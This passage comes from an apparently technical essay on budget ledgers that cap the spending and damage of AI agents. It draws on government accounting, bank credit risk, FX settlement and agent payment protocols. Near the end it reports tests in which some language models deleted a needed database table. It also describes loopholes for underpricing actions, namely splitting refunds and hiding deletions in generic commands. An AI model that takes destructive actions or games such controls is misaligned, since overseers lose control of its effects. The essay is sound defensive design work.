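The Airlock never removes or lowers an entry, so late charges stay covered even after the agent's session ends, as long as nobody issues new instructions or changes the existing limits. But unlike O'Neil's escrow method, it never returns the unused part of a reservation to the budget.

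The proof depends on assumptions about the provider. Total charges under an instruction, including fees and retries, must never exceed its limit. The provider must refuse any charge without an instruction and must recognize a repeated identifier as the same request. If it lets merchants go 10% over the limit, the ledger has to reserve $990 for a $900 card. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the parties, who don't build this service, must find a provider that supports these conditions or accept the risk. Model providers that bill for uncapped hidden reasoning would fail the first condition.

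There are also two conditions on the buyer's side: only the Airlock may hold the payment credentials, and the ledger has to match the account at the start, which is easiest with a new account. If all the conditions hold, the budget is safe even from a hostile agent.

### Drafts awaiting approval

A draft order that needs a manager's approval can't take effect on its own, so it adds no exposure. But the agent can overspend if the software checks the budget when the agent writes the draft and not when the manager approves it. If $1,000 were left in the budget, three $900 drafts could each pass the check. If the manager later approved all three, $2,700 of orders would go out.

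The software can reserve money for each draft, or it can wait until a draft is approved to check the limit and reserve the money. Reserving early ensures that an approved order will fit within the limit, but only one of the three drafts would reach the manager. Waiting lets the manager choose among them and is probably better where people reject many drafts.

A later review delays counting only if it is a real decision. The US tax agency owes an informant nothing until it has assessed the information, collected the unpaid tax and decided on a reward, so GAO dates the obligation from that decision. A court-appointed lawyer's fee counts from the appointment, because the court's later review only checks whether the expenses are reasonable. By the same reasoning, an agent's order should count from the start if the reviewer can only adjust the amount, or if the system approves the order automatically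 when nobody responds.

### Standing orders

With a standing order, one authorization can lead to many payments. If a contract binds the buyer to pay $200 a month for a year, the full $2,400 should count at signing. GAO treats future rent under a lease this way. If the contract only sets terms for later orders, GAO counts any guaranteed minimum at signing and each further order when the buying agency places it. An option to buy more counts only when the agency uses it.

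A cloud computing job that runs until someone stops it has no fixed total to reserve. For this case, Ciliberto and colleagues require that

bill so far + (charging rate × time needed to stop) ≤ budget

Suppose the budget is $1,000, the bill so far is $900, and the jobs cost $20 an hour and take up to half an hour to stop. The total to count is $910, which includes $10 for the time the jobs may take to stop. If the control software will leave them running for another four hours before it checks again, it must count those hours too, which brings the total to $990. Five hours would bring it to $1,010, so the software has to check sooner or stop the jobs.

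This seems to contradict GAO's view that a right to cancel doesn't remove an obligation. But the control software is designed to stop the jobs before the money runs out, and the agent can't prevent it. The AmeriCorps agency could suspend enrollment, but might never have done so.

### Jobs that depend on a condition

Suppose an agent arranges to buy $800 of steel if the price falls below a certain level. If the instruction goes to a supplier, a price change alone can then trigger the purchase, so the $800 should count as soon as the budget check authorizes the instruction. If the instruction stays in the agent's runtime, and the runtime checks the budget again when the price falls, the order can count from that second check. This leaves the $800 available in the meantime, but the budget may be full when the price drops.

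Federal accounting also distinguishes conditions by who controls them. *The Indispensable Red Book*, from the National Contract Management Association, describes contracts that create no liability until funds become available and the agency tells the contractor to proceed. The contractor can't trigger the liability alone, so an agency can sign such a contract before it has the money.

Other contingent liabilities, such as an undecided claim, depend on outside events. They are too uncertain to record as obligations, but Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law* warns that an agency that ignores one could violate the Antideficiency Act if it becomes a real debt. That is a reason to reserve part of an impact budget for any outside trigger that the runtime can't block.

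### Offers the other side can accept at any time

GAO and SEC staff treat open offers in opposite ways. In a 1955 case, the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, had published an offer to buy chrome ore up to a maximum quantity. GAO held that no obligation existed until a producer responded and the two sides signed a contract. SEC staff treat a firm quote (a binding offer to trade at a stated price) as an order, so it counts toward the broker's limit before anyone accepts it.

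GAO wants to know whether a binding agreement exists, partly so that agencies charge it to the right year. The SEC wants to stop a broker from taking on more exposure than it can handle, which is much closer to the purpose of an impact budget. If an agent emails ten suppliers a binding offer to buy a $900 pump, its owner could owe $9,000 before the agent reads any reply, so the ledger needs a reservation for every offer before the emails go out. Asking suppliers for a price needs no reservation because it doesn't commit the owner to anything.

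## When a reservation may be released

A database using the escrow method can always determine whether a transaction committed or aborted, because it carries out both itself. An agent's ledger depends on suppliers, banks and other outside systems to report the outcome, and their reports can be late, wrong or missing. If the ledger releases a reservation too early, another agent can spend money that the original order still needs. Holding every doubtful reservation forever gradually ties up the budget in orders that will never be delivered.

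### Six ways a reservation can end

Suppose the ledger holds $500 for one order. The entries for each outcome are:

| Outcome | Reservations (R) | Settled effects (S) | Free budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order completes for $460 | −$500 | +$460 | +$40 |
| The order completes for $560 | −$500 | +$560 | −$60 |
| The supplier confirms that the order failed | −$500 | $0 | +$500 |
| The supplier confirms a cancellation, with a $25 fee | −$500 | +$25 | +$475 |
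| The order expires unused and can no longer take effect | −$500 | $0 | +$500 |
| Nobody knows what happened | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If an order costs $40 less than the amount reserved for it, the $40 should return to the budget only once the supplier can no longer add to the bill. If freight charges are still to come, the $40 should stay reserved.

The cap relies on orders not costing more than their reservations. If an order with a $500 reservation costs $560, the ledger still has to record the full $560, even if that takes the total over the cap, because the extra $60 is part of the agent's actual spending. If the total does go over, the ledger should block new orders until the total falls or the owner raises the cap. If the supplier asks before charging more, the agent can reserve the extra $60 first.

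A confirmed failure justifies releasing the full reservation only if it covers the whole order. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a batch update may change some records and then return an error. Similarly, a supplier might ship $200 of a $500 order and report a problem with the rest. The ledger should move $200 to settled effects, and release the other $300 only if the supplier has canceled the remaining items. If they are on back order, the $300 stays reserved.

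A cancellation request does not release the reservation in the ledger, because the supplier may already have shipped the order. The request can also time out, and then the agent does not know the outcome of the cancellation or the order.

### Why a timer is not enough

Giving every reservation a time limit would keep a crashed program from tying up money indefinitely, but a reservation expiring in the ledger has no effect on the order itself.

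A $10,000 budget has $9,500 already spent or reserved. At 9:00 an agent reserves the last $500 and sends an order, which waits in the supplier's queue. The ledger's timer releases the $500 at 10:00, and another agent spends it on a second order at 10:15. At 11:00 the supplier processes the first order. The total spent or reserved is now $10,500, although both orders passed the budget check.

Expiry is safe if the order carries its own deadline and the supplier enforces it. The details of enforcement matter, because some services check a request's authority when they accept it and others check when they act on it. Zhu and colleagues model both kinds. If an order is valid until noon and the supplier checks only on acceptance, it could accept the order at 11:59 and ship two days later. The earliest safe release is then

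order's expiry + longest processing time + longest reporting delay

With two days of processing and a reporting delay of up to four hours, the ledger can't release the money until 4 p.m. two days later. Even then, it needs to check the supplier's records, because the deadline rules out a future charge but the order may have gone through before it. The processing time drops out of the formula if the supplier checks the deadline when it acts. If the supplier doesn't guarantee a maximum processing time, the ledger can't safely release the money after any fixed wait.

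### A $500 order with no reply

Suppose an agent sends a $500 order and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the supplier may have accepted it but the reply was lost, or the order may still be in a queue. The agent needs the goods, so it has a reason to try again.

Whether that is safe depends on the idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognize a repeat. If the agent retries with the same key, the supplier treats every attempt as the same order. That order can take effect at most once, so exposure stays at $500 and the original reservation covers all the attempts.

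If the agent retries with a new key, the supplier treats the retry as a separate order. Both orders could go through, so exposure rises to $1,000 and the agent needs another $500 reservation before it sends the retry. Five attempts with five different keys would require $2,500 in reservations.

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), a benchmark of payment problems, includes both kinds of retry. If the first payment went through, retrying with the original key does nothing, while retrying with a fresh key charges the full value of the order again. The agent can't tell the two calls apart when it makes them, and the difference shows up only later.

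Zhu and colleagues allow for services that recognize a key only for a set period. If a supplier deletes keys after 24 hours, a retry the next day could create a second order even with the original key, so the retry needs its own reservation. The ledger entry should include the key so that a restarted agent can reuse it.

Asking the supplier about the order is safer than sending it again, but a reply of "no such order" doesn't by itself justify releasing the reservation, because the order may still be in the queue or the supplier's records may be out of date.

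### Charging for an unknown outcome

Zhang's Agent libOS runtime classifies outcomes as committed, failed or unknown. When an outcome is unknown, it releases the whole reservation only if it can certify that the operation never started. If contact with the outside service may have begun and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum it reserved as used.

After a crash, Agent libOS doesn't resend the request. It may look for a receipt, but only if the connection to that service includes a procedure for doing so.

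For the $500 order, charging the maximum would move $500 from reservations to settled effects. Exposure would not change, but the entry would look finished, so people might not check it again. Zhang applies the rule to quantities such as tokens, tool calls and computing time, where an overcharge is usually too small to be worth investigating. For money, it is probably better to leave the reservation open until a statement or a person resolves it. Each unresolved $500 order takes up 5% of a $10,000 budget.

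Zhu and colleagues propose a method for resolving such cases, called Evidence-Guided Recovery. The software keeps a list of every situation that fits what it has observed. It allows an action only if the action would cause no new violation in any of those situations, even the unlikely ones. It uses probabilities to help choose among the allowed actions, which include asking for information, waiting, retrying, undoing a step and handing the case to a person.

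The same approach gives a release rule for a ledger. At first, the $500 order could be lost, completed or queued. If the supplier's records are current and show no order, the software can rule out "completed", but the order could still be queued. If the supplier guarantees that it processes or drops queued orders within an hour, a second check after that hour that again shows no order can rule out "queued" as well, and the ledger can release the money. Without such a guarantee, waiting never settles whether the order is still queued. Zhu and colleagues represent this case with a permanent "unknown delay" marker that prevents the software from certifying the task as complete.

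In a test of the method on 37 simulated cases, a planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28, as did each of three simpler methods that used the same safety check. The extra planning saved four units of simulated fees but required more computation.

The planner made a bigger difference when it advised language models. Two small models each attempted 29 of the cases twice, once with the planner's recommended next step and once with only the evidence. They certified 30 of 58 completions with the advice and 9 without it, and they proposed fewer actions with it (272 versus 399). Since simple rules had matched the planner when working alone, advice from those rules might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

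All the methods also received a complete list of possible delays and outcomes for each service. An agent dealing with an unfamiliar supplier would need a source for that list, and it could release reserved money too soon if the list omitted a possibility.

### Settlement risk in foreign exchange

Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades. A foreign exchange trade involves two payments in different currencies, often made in different time zones, so one bank may pay hours before it receives anything in return.

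On June 26, 1974, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt at 3:30 p.m. Other banks had already paid it Deutsche marks in Frankfurt that day and were expecting dollars in New York. Herstatt's correspondent bank there, which handled its dollar payments, then stopped all outgoing payments from its account. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) describes how banks began delaying their own payments until they had confirmation that the other side had paid. This halted cross-border payments, and the turmoil eased only after major central banks signalled that they would supply enough cash.

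The Basel Committee's *Supervisory guidance for managing risks associated with the settlement of foreign exchange* (2013), written by an international group of bank supervisors, defines this exposure as starting when the bank can no longer be certain of recalling or cancelling its payment and ending when it receives the other currency with finality. Banks are still supposed to check their limits before they trade, but they can back out until the cancellation deadline.

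That deadline can be earlier than it looks. If cancelling a queued payment takes manual work, it may be too late for the bank to stop the payment even though the payment order hasn't been sent yet. An agent's software could have the same problem if it offers a cancel button after the supplier has started processing the order.

An earlier version of the guidance, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Guidance for Managing Settlement Risk in Foreign Exchange Transactions* (2000), separates two periods that could easily be confused in a ledger. During the period of irrevocability, the bank can't stop its own payment and hasn't yet received the payment due in return. This can last two or three days, or longer over a weekend. A period of uncertainty follows, when the money should have arrived but the bank hasn't checked.

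Suppose a bank buys $10 million a day from one trading partner. Each payment becomes irrevocable two days before the matching receipt is due, and the bank needs another day to check what arrived. Its exposure is at least $20 million and could be as much as $30 million, because the latest receipts might be missing. If the bank assumed that every receipt had arrived on time, it would appear to be within a $25 million limit.

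The Basel Committee tells banks to assume that unconfirmed money hasn't arrived. A bank shouldn't treat money as received just because it has heard nothing about a default, or because it has a provisional credit that a payment system could still reverse. The committee's 2013 guidance, which it lists as current, keeps the rule about unconfirmed receipts.

In April 2025, banks settled more than $14 trillion of foreign exchange obligations on an average day. According to the BIS, about 10% of this, or more than $1.4 trillion, still had no protection against the other side failing to pay. Another 36% went through systems that make each payment only if the other one also goes through, which removes the risk of paying without being paid. The remaining 54% used methods that reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

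About $347 billion of the unprotected daily total could have gone through one of the safer systems. The BIS mentions missed cutoff times and tight payment schedules as possible reasons it didn't. These figures can't be compared with the 2019 and 2022 surveys because the method changed, but comparison with a similar survey from 2006 suggests real progress. Excluding transfers within banking groups, the unprotected share fell from 32% to 15%.

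Trades rarely fail to settle. Trades due in April 2025 and still unsettled at the end of the month came to about 0.01% of the amount settled. Even so, banks count the full value of an unprotected trade because they would lose that amount if the other side collapsed.

### What waiting for finality costs

Sharma's benchmark penalizes both acting too early and waiting. In each of its 321 simulated tasks, a merchant has submitted a customer's payment but doesn't yet know whether it will settle. The payment processor, the accounts, the order system and the bank feed may have conflicting records because messages between them arrive late, twice or not at all. The agent can ship the goods, retry the payment, issue a refund, wait or ask for help. It can also check an authoritative source, which returns "unknown" until the payment has an outcome. The agent has eight simulated minutes to ship before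 the customer cancels.

The tasks include 45 pairs of twins. When the agent makes its decision, the two tasks in a pair look identical in all four systems and the authoritative source returns "unknown" for both, but one payment will settle and the other will fail. An agent that acts immediately cannot tell which twin it has.

Sharma compared several hand-written policies over five runs of every task. Loss in the table is relative to a reference policy that knows in advance how the payment will end:

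| Policy | Correct decisions, all tasks | Loss if the payment settles | Loss if the payment fails | Average loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on the first sign of payment | 65.7% | $113.07 | $393.99 | $253.53 |
| Choose at random | 21.5% | $277.53 | $227.65 | $252.59 |
| Wait for finality | 85.4% | $199.42 | $8.40 | $103.91 |

Shipping on the first sign ranked second by accuracy, excluding the reference policy, but had the worst loss on the twins, slightly worse than choosing at random. Its accuracy looks good because most of the simulated payments settle, so shipping early is usually correct. A ledger that releases a reservation on the first sign of failure runs a similar risk.

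Waiting was also more reliable. It got the same 85.4% of tasks right in all five runs, while a policy that repeatedly checked the ordinary systems got 54.0% right in a single run but only 17.4% right in all five. However, on twins whose payment settled, waiting lost more than shipping immediately did. Almost all of its remaining loss across the benchmark came from payments whose outcome arrived after the shipping deadline, and these lost about $245 per case.

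On a smaller set of 86 episodes, the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash made the right decision 93.0% of the time, the same as the waiting policy, but its average loss was higher, at $13.99 compared with $6.30 for the waiting policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the right decision 87.2% of the time, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.0%. The models consulted the authoritative source in 99.6% of episodes without being told to prefer it, and they almost never took an irreversible action too early.

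Sharma tried two other models, but rate limits cut off nearly all of their episodes, so the results come from one company's models, with one prompt. The benchmark also makes finality unusually easy to check. A purchasing agent whose supplier has no authoritative source would have to infer finality from conflicting records, which the winning policy never had to do.

### When verification is mistaken for settlement

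x402, a protocol from Coinbase, lets a program pay for a web page or service as part of its request. The agent signs a payment authorization, and the seller usually asks an intermediary called a facilitator to verify that the signature is valid and that the agent has enough money at that moment. The payment settles later, when a blockchain records the transfer.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models x402 and three other agent payment systems. It shows that a transaction can go wrong even when each step is valid by itself, because different parties handle authorization, payment and delivery at different times. Of its 86 test cases, 40 revealed previously undocumented inconsistencies.

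Treating a verified payment as settled can cost the seller a lot of money. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, sent 50 requests at once to a paid AI service, using an allowance worth one cent. Every request passed verification because none of the earlier ones had reached the blockchain yet, which is the check-then-act race again. The service answered all 50, but only four payments settled, leaving about 98% of the work unpaid.

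Sellers can lose money even when the facilitator is honest. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, found that up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid in their tests when the server released the goods before the payment was final. Waiting for more blocks to follow the payment makes a reversal less likely. For the Base blockchain, they recommend waiting for at least three blocks (about six seconds) for purchases under $1 and 12 blocks (about 24 seconds) for those over $10.

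The buyer's ledger has the opposite problem. Ling and colleagues explain that a facilitator can time out and report that settlement failed while the payment is still pending. If the ledger releases the reservation and the payment then goes through, the agent may have spent the same money twice. In another attack that Li and colleagues demonstrated on a test network, someone copies the authorization and submits it first. The buyer pays, but the server replies that payment is still required. An agent that believes this reply will probably sign a second payment.

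For a fixed-price payment, the buyer can check the blockchain instead. Each authorization has an expiry time and a one-time number, and the payment token's records show whether anyone has used that number. The ledger can safely release the money once the authorization has expired and the final record shows that the number is unused.

x402 also has a pay-per-use version, in which the buyer signs a spending cap and the seller charges against it. The individual charges have no one-time numbers. Ling and colleagues showed that someone who gets hold of a $1 authorization for a one-cent call can reuse it for up to 99 more calls. If the ledger recorded one cent after the first call and released the other 99, it would have nothing set aside for the rest. It has to hold the full dollar until the authorization expires or the buyer has confirmed that it is no longer valid.

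## How much a pending commitment should count

Reserving a full dollar for a call that ends up costing one cent protects the budget, but an agent with many such calls open will soon have nothing left to spend. The ledger could instead count each commitment at less than its maximum cost, since some orders never fill and others cost less than the maximum. The agent can then do more work with the same budget, but its spending could exceed the cap.

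### Four possible weights

Suppose commitment i adds an amount aᵢ if it takes effect, which happens with probability pᵢ, and let Lᵢ be the amount it ends up adding. The ledger must assign a total weight W to all open commitments. This weight replaces R in the basic rule, which becomes S + W ≤ B.

| Weight | Formula for W | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | Σaᵢ | The final total cannot exceed the cap |
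| Expected value | Σpᵢaᵢ | The count is right on average, but any single period can go over |
| Quantile at level q | The smallest x for which P(ΣLᵢ ≤ x) ≥ q | The total stays within the cap with probability q or more, if the probabilities are right |
| Worst case | The largest possible value of ΣLᵢ | The cap holds if the list of possible outcomes is complete |

The worst case equals face value when every order has a fixed price and any of them could fill. But an agent might order 50 valves at whatever price applies on delivery, or schedule an email to everyone who matches a filter. The ledger then needs an upper limit, such as a maximum price or a maximum number of recipients. Without one, no reservation is sure to cover the commitment, and the runtime should refuse the action.

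### One hundred small orders

Take 100 open orders of $1,000, each with a 5% chance of filling, independently of the others. Their face value is $100,000 and their expected total is

100 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $5,000

The probability that exactly k orders fill is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k orders from 100. Adding these up gives a 98.9% chance that ten or fewer fill and a 99.6% chance that eleven or fewer do. The 99th percentile is therefore $11,000.

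A reservation of $5,000 would be too small 38% of the time, and one of $11,000 about 0.4% of the time. With $10,000 of free budget, an agent could place 10 of these orders if it reserved their face value, 98 if it reserved the 99th percentile, and 200 if it reserved the expected value. If it placed all 200, it would have a 42% chance of overspending.

The quantile is only as accurate as its inputs. If the true chance of filling is 10%, the total exceeds $11,000 about 30% of the time. A shared cause, such as a supplier restocking, could make an overrun much more likely still. Even a 1% chance of an overrun each month adds up to about 11% over a year.

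The ledger has to calculate the quantile for all the orders together. If each order had only a 0.5% chance of filling, its 99th percentile would be zero. Adding up the percentiles of 100 such orders would reserve nothing, although there is a 39% chance that at least one order fills.

Any discount on a pending order also means that the ledger's total will rise when the order fills. If an order counted at $50 fills for $1,000, the total rises by $950 without anyone authorizing anything new. Counting orders at face value prevents this, but a ledger with discounts needs a plan for it, such as blocking new orders and trying to cancel open ones.

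### Contracts whose value moves before settlement

An agent sometimes knows that a commitment will settle but not for how much. Suppose it signs a contract on $10,000 of copper that settles in cash in six months. The agent's owner will then pay the difference if the copper is worth less than $10,000, or receive it if the copper is worth more. The contract is worth roughly nothing at signing, so a ledger based only on current value would count it as zero.

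Banks deal with this by estimating potential future exposure, a high percentile of what the other side could owe them at a later date. The Basel Committee keeps such contracts out of its rules for credit lines and covers them in separate standards. An agent's ledger can make the same calculation for what its owner could come to owe. If price changes roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% a year, the 99th percentile after six months is

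2.33 × 0.20 × √0.5 × $10,000 ≈ $3,300

This figure needs updating as the price moves. If copper falls to $8,000 after three months, the owner is already $2,000 behind and the price could fall further:

$2,000 + 2.33 × 0.20 × √0.25 × $8,000 ≈ $3,900

The reserve is now about $600 too small, but there is no new action for the ledger to block. Reserving the maximum loss at signing avoids this problem. The buyer's maximum loss is $10,000, provided the price can't go below zero. The seller has no maximum loss to reserve, because the price could rise without limit.

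### How banks count undrawn credit

A bank that offers a credit line knows neither whether the customer will use it nor how much the customer will borrow. Under the Basel Committee's current standard, banks multiply the undrawn amount by a credit conversion factor:

exposure = drawn amount + conversion factor × undrawn amount

| Conversion factor | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 100% | Guarantees of someone's debt, and agreements to buy assets at a later date |
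| 50% | Performance bonds, bid bonds and promises to back a borrower's issues of notes |
| 40% | Other commitments, including ordinary credit lines |
| 20% | Letters of credit for trade in goods, lasting less than a year |
| 10% | Commitments that the bank can cancel at any time without notice |

Suppose a company has a $10 million credit line and has drawn $4 million. At 40%, the undrawn $6 million counts as $2.4 million, so the bank's exposure is $6.4 million. If the bank could cancel the line at any time, the undrawn amount would count at 10%, and the exposure would be $4.6 million.

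The company could still draw the entire $10 million. The conversion factor helps determine how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses across many borrowers, and it doesn't cap what any one of them owes. An impact budget is closer to the credit limit, which is a reason to be careful about applying the same percentages to it.

Even a credit line that the bank can cancel at will counts as some exposure. The Basel Committee tells national supervisors to consider a higher conversion factor where constraints limit banks' ability to cancel in practice. The European Banking Authority's final report on the subject, EBA (2025), proposes standards that cover such constraints for EU banks. A purchasing agent may face a similar constraint if it can legally cancel an order but needs the parts to keep a factory running.

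National regulators may exempt certain business arrangements entirely, but only if the bank receives no fee, the customer must apply for each drawing, and the bank is free to refuse after checking the customer's credit at that moment. This matches the earlier test for when an action starts to count, because each drawing needs another decision by the bank.

#### Exposure at default

Some banks make their own estimates instead of using the standard percentages. They predict exposure at default, which is how much a borrower will owe on failing to pay. One common formula is

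EAD = B + f × (L − B)

Here B is the current balance (elsewhere it is the budget), L is the credit limit, and f is the share of the unused credit that the borrower will draw before defaulting. If f is 70%, the company with the $10 million line has an exposure at default of $8.2 million.

Banks estimate f from borrowers who defaulted, using each one's position a year before default. For corporate borrowers, the Basel Committee requires at least seven years of data and a margin for error, which must be larger if defaults and drawings tend to rise together. A bank that averaged over all its customers would probably set f too low, since a company running out of cash has more reason to use its credit line. By the same logic, a ledger's fill rates should be estimated from periods when the agent was close to its cap, because that is when a wrong estimate causes an overrun.

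Cases that went over the limit belong in the data too. If a borrower with a $100,000 limit goes from owing $99,000 to owing $103,000 at default, f is 400%. The Basel Committee considers it ineffective to cap such values at 100% or drop them, and suggests using a different formula when a credit line is almost fully drawn. An agent's purchasing records should likewise include orders that cost more than their reservations.

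### Undrawn credit in March 2020

Greenwald, Krainer and Paul (2023), in *The Credit Line Channel*, studied large US banks that make roughly half of the country's commercial and industrial loans. From 2012 to 2019, companies had on average borrowed $941 billion of the $2,231 billion these banks had committed, leaving more than half, $1,290 billion, undrawn. The undrawn amount was stable over time, so a model trained on those years would have had little basis for predicting a sudden change.

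When the COVID-19 pandemic reached the US, listed companies drew more than $300 billion from their credit lines in three weeks, according to *What explains the crash of bank stock prices during COVID 19*. Riskier companies drew much of this. The World Bank's *The corporate “dash for cash” and banks’ pullback from risk-taking* puts the total between early March and the end of April at about $500 billion. Greenwald and colleagues found that drawings on existing credit lines explained almost all of the rise in bank lending to companies.

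Most undrawn credit nevertheless stayed undrawn. If the lending outside Greenwald and colleagues' data had a similar share of unused credit, companies had about $2.6 trillion available and drew roughly a fifth of it. This estimate is crude, but well below the 40% conversion factor. *How Cash-Hungry Firms Could Bite $700 Billion Out of Banks* (Bloomberg Law, 2020) reports that companies drew about 30% of their available credit in the 2008 financial crisis, which is also well below 40%. March 2020 is therefore strong evidence that undrawn credit should not be counted at zero, and weaker evidence that a 40% weight is too high for a large and varied group of borrowers.

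Borrowers vary widely around this average. Acharya, Jager and Steffen (2023), in *Contingent Credit Under Stress*, found that companies with junk credit ratings draw about twice as large a share of their credit lines as those with stronger ratings, and that both groups roughly double their usage in a widespread crisis. Chodorow-Reich, Darmouni and colleagues, in *Bank Liquidity Provision Across the Firm Size Distribution*, found that in 2020 small companies, unlike large ones, did not draw down their lines even though they wanted credit. This fits their prediction that lenders have more discretion over small borrowers.

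Acharya and colleagues describe a credit line as an option that the bank has sold. The borrower decides when to use it, and tends to do so when other money is scarce. An agent that sends suppliers a binding offer to buy pumps at $900 has given them a similar option. If the market price falls to $700, suppliers who ignored the offer for months have a reason to accept it. Past acceptance rates are a poor guide to how many will accept then, unless the price has fallen before.

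Banks managed to pay out the money in 2020. Li, Strahan and Zhang (2020), in *Banks as Lenders of First Resort*, attribute this to strong capital and to money arriving at the same time from depositors and the Federal Reserve. Even so, Greenwald and colleagues found that banks with larger drawdowns cut other lending more, especially smaller loans. An impact budget has a fixed cap and no central bank to replenish it, so unexpected fills reduce what is left for later orders.

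### Discounting orders when the agent affects the odds

The SEC expects brokers that discount open orders to keep checking the accuracy of their risk models and to adjust their method when the models are wrong. It also suggests early warnings when a customer approaches a limit.

These terms suit trading strategies whose orders predictably go unfilled. An agent's fill rate may be less predictable, because the agent chooses the prices and suppliers and decides which orders to cancel. Suppose 5% of its low offers have succeeded, and the ledger therefore counts each $1,000 offer as $50. If a deadline approaches and the agent starts offering the full asking price, most of its orders may fill. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the budget.

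Cancellations can also make the ledger understate pending commitments. If an agent places 1,000 orders, cancels 900 and lets 100 fill, its recorded fill rate is 10%. At that rate, the ledger would count another 100 orders of $1,000 each at an expected $10,000. But if the agent cancels none of them, they could cost $100,000.

Monitoring the model would catch these changes, but probably too late. At a 5% fill rate, there is only about a 3% chance that ten or more of 100 orders will fill. Ten fills would therefore be a reasonable point to raise an alarm, but the agent would already have spent $10,000 by then.

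Traders can also change their fill rates by offering better prices, so the difference from an agent is partly one of degree. The SEC's answer for trading is to keep the controls with the broker, because a customer in charge of its own limits "would be policing itself." An agent's owner can apply the same principle by keeping the discount model out of the agent's reach. That doesn't stop the agent from changing the behavior that the model measures, so the discount needs further conditions:

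- The ledger should estimate the discount only from failures that outsiders decide, such as a supplier running out of stock, and ignore the agent's own cancellations.
- A change in pricing or suppliers should return new orders to face value until there is enough data on them.
- A second limit should apply to face value.

The second limit restores a firm guarantee. With a normal budget of B and an absolute maximum of M, the ledger requires both

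S + W ≤ B and S + R ≤ M

where R is the face value of all open orders. If B is $10,000 and M is $15,000, the agent can use discounts to place more orders, but the final total can't exceed $15,000 even if every order fills. An owner who couldn't tolerate $15,000 should set M equal to B, which removes the discount.

### Pricing actions that have no price

Some actions, such as deleting a database table, have no face value for the ledger to start from. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes the Actuarial Action Interface, software that sits between an agent and its tools and charges each action to a budget, as an insurer might. It sorts actions into seven classes, each with a safe default to use when the budget doesn't cover the original request.

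| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | List the tables in a database | The action itself |
| Additive write | Add a row | The action itself |
| Low monetary | Issue a small coupon | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Update a row | Preview the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Record the proposed deletion in a log |
| High monetary | Issue a large refund | Draft the refund for a person to approve |
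| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass the request to a person |

The charge for an action is the extra loss it could cause compared with its safe default:

charge = loss from the action − loss from the safe default

If a refund might lose $300 and leaving it as a draft would lose $40 by annoying customers, the charge is the difference, $260. The software can't measure these losses in advance, so it reserves an estimate plus a safety margin. Actions in the first three classes are their own safe defaults, so their charge is zero.

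When the software can't determine which action a model is requesting, it lists up to five plausible readings and assigns the largest reserve among them. If a garbled request could mean an update with a reserve of 175 units or a deletion with a reserve of 1,000, the software assigns 1,000. Otherwise a model could appear safer by writing unclear requests. If the software finds no plausible reading, it reports the failure separately and assigns no reserve.

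#### What the reserves guarantee

Chen allows each action s a small probability αₛ of losing more than its reserve. If these probabilities add up to no more than α, the chance that at least one action will lose more than its reserve is also at most α. Unlike the calculation for the 100 orders, this bound does not require the actions to be independent.

This protection can require a large reserve. To keep the total chance at 1% across 100 orders, the method allows each order 0.01%. If each order has a 5% chance of costing $1,000, each needs the full $1,000 in reserve. The total reserve is then $100,000, compared with $11,000 for the joint quantile. The method reserves less than an action's maximum loss only when its largest losses are very unlikely. It also never returns the unused part of a reserve to the budget.

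The guarantee requires each reserve to be large enough with the stated probability. Chen plans to test that condition on new data.

#### The database test

Chen tested the interface on two tasks, using three language models and a live Postgres database. In the first task, the agent had to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. In the second, it had to clean up rows marked as out of date. A mistake counted as $1,350 in the first task and $700 in the second. Each model did each task five times under each of five combinations of rules and budget, for 150 runs in all.

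With a budget of 500 units and safe defaults, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500 units, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini deleted the needed table every time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs. The larger budget allowed the deletion in every run, so the outcome depended on whether the model attempted it.

The result at 500 units is less impressive than it sounds, because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,360 units, and a rule banning deletions would have prevented the same losses. The test shows that these models did not get around the gate, but not that 6,360 units is the right reserve. It also covers only two tasks, and the losses came from the test's assumptions.

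Separate tests found two ways to get an action at too low a price. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons needed none because each was under the cap for small payments. Chen fixed this by adding up related payments to the same customer. For a total of E dollars above 50, the reserve is now

1.5 × (E − 50)

which gives 675 for $500 however the agent divides it. The software also checks the whole bundle before releasing any part.

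The other loophole was a general tool for sending database commands. When the software treated a table deletion sent through it as an ordinary external commitment, it reserved 230 units instead of 1,000. The improved version reads the command and weights the deletion it contains, but recognizes only the command patterns in the test. Even when the arithmetic is correct, an action's weight depends on a classifier that the agent may be able to confuse.

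### Separate budgets for money, data loss and disclosure

A single budget for different kinds of harm needs an exchange rate between them. If one budget covered both databases and refunds using Chen's unit values, the 6,360 units needed to delete a table would also be enough for about $4,290 in refunds to one customer. An owner who raised the budget to allow one deletion might not realize that this also allowed the refunds.

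A common unit is reasonable when the owner knows what repair costs. If restoring a deleted record from a backup takes $2 of staff time, deleting 500 records can count as $1,000. Disclosure is much harder to price, because nobody can make the recipient forget a medical record. At an assumed $5 per disclosed record, an agent with a $10,000 budget could disclose up to 2,000 records.

The alternative is a separate cap for each kind of harm. For every unit k, the ledger requires

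Sₖ + Rₖ + rₖ ≤ Bₖ

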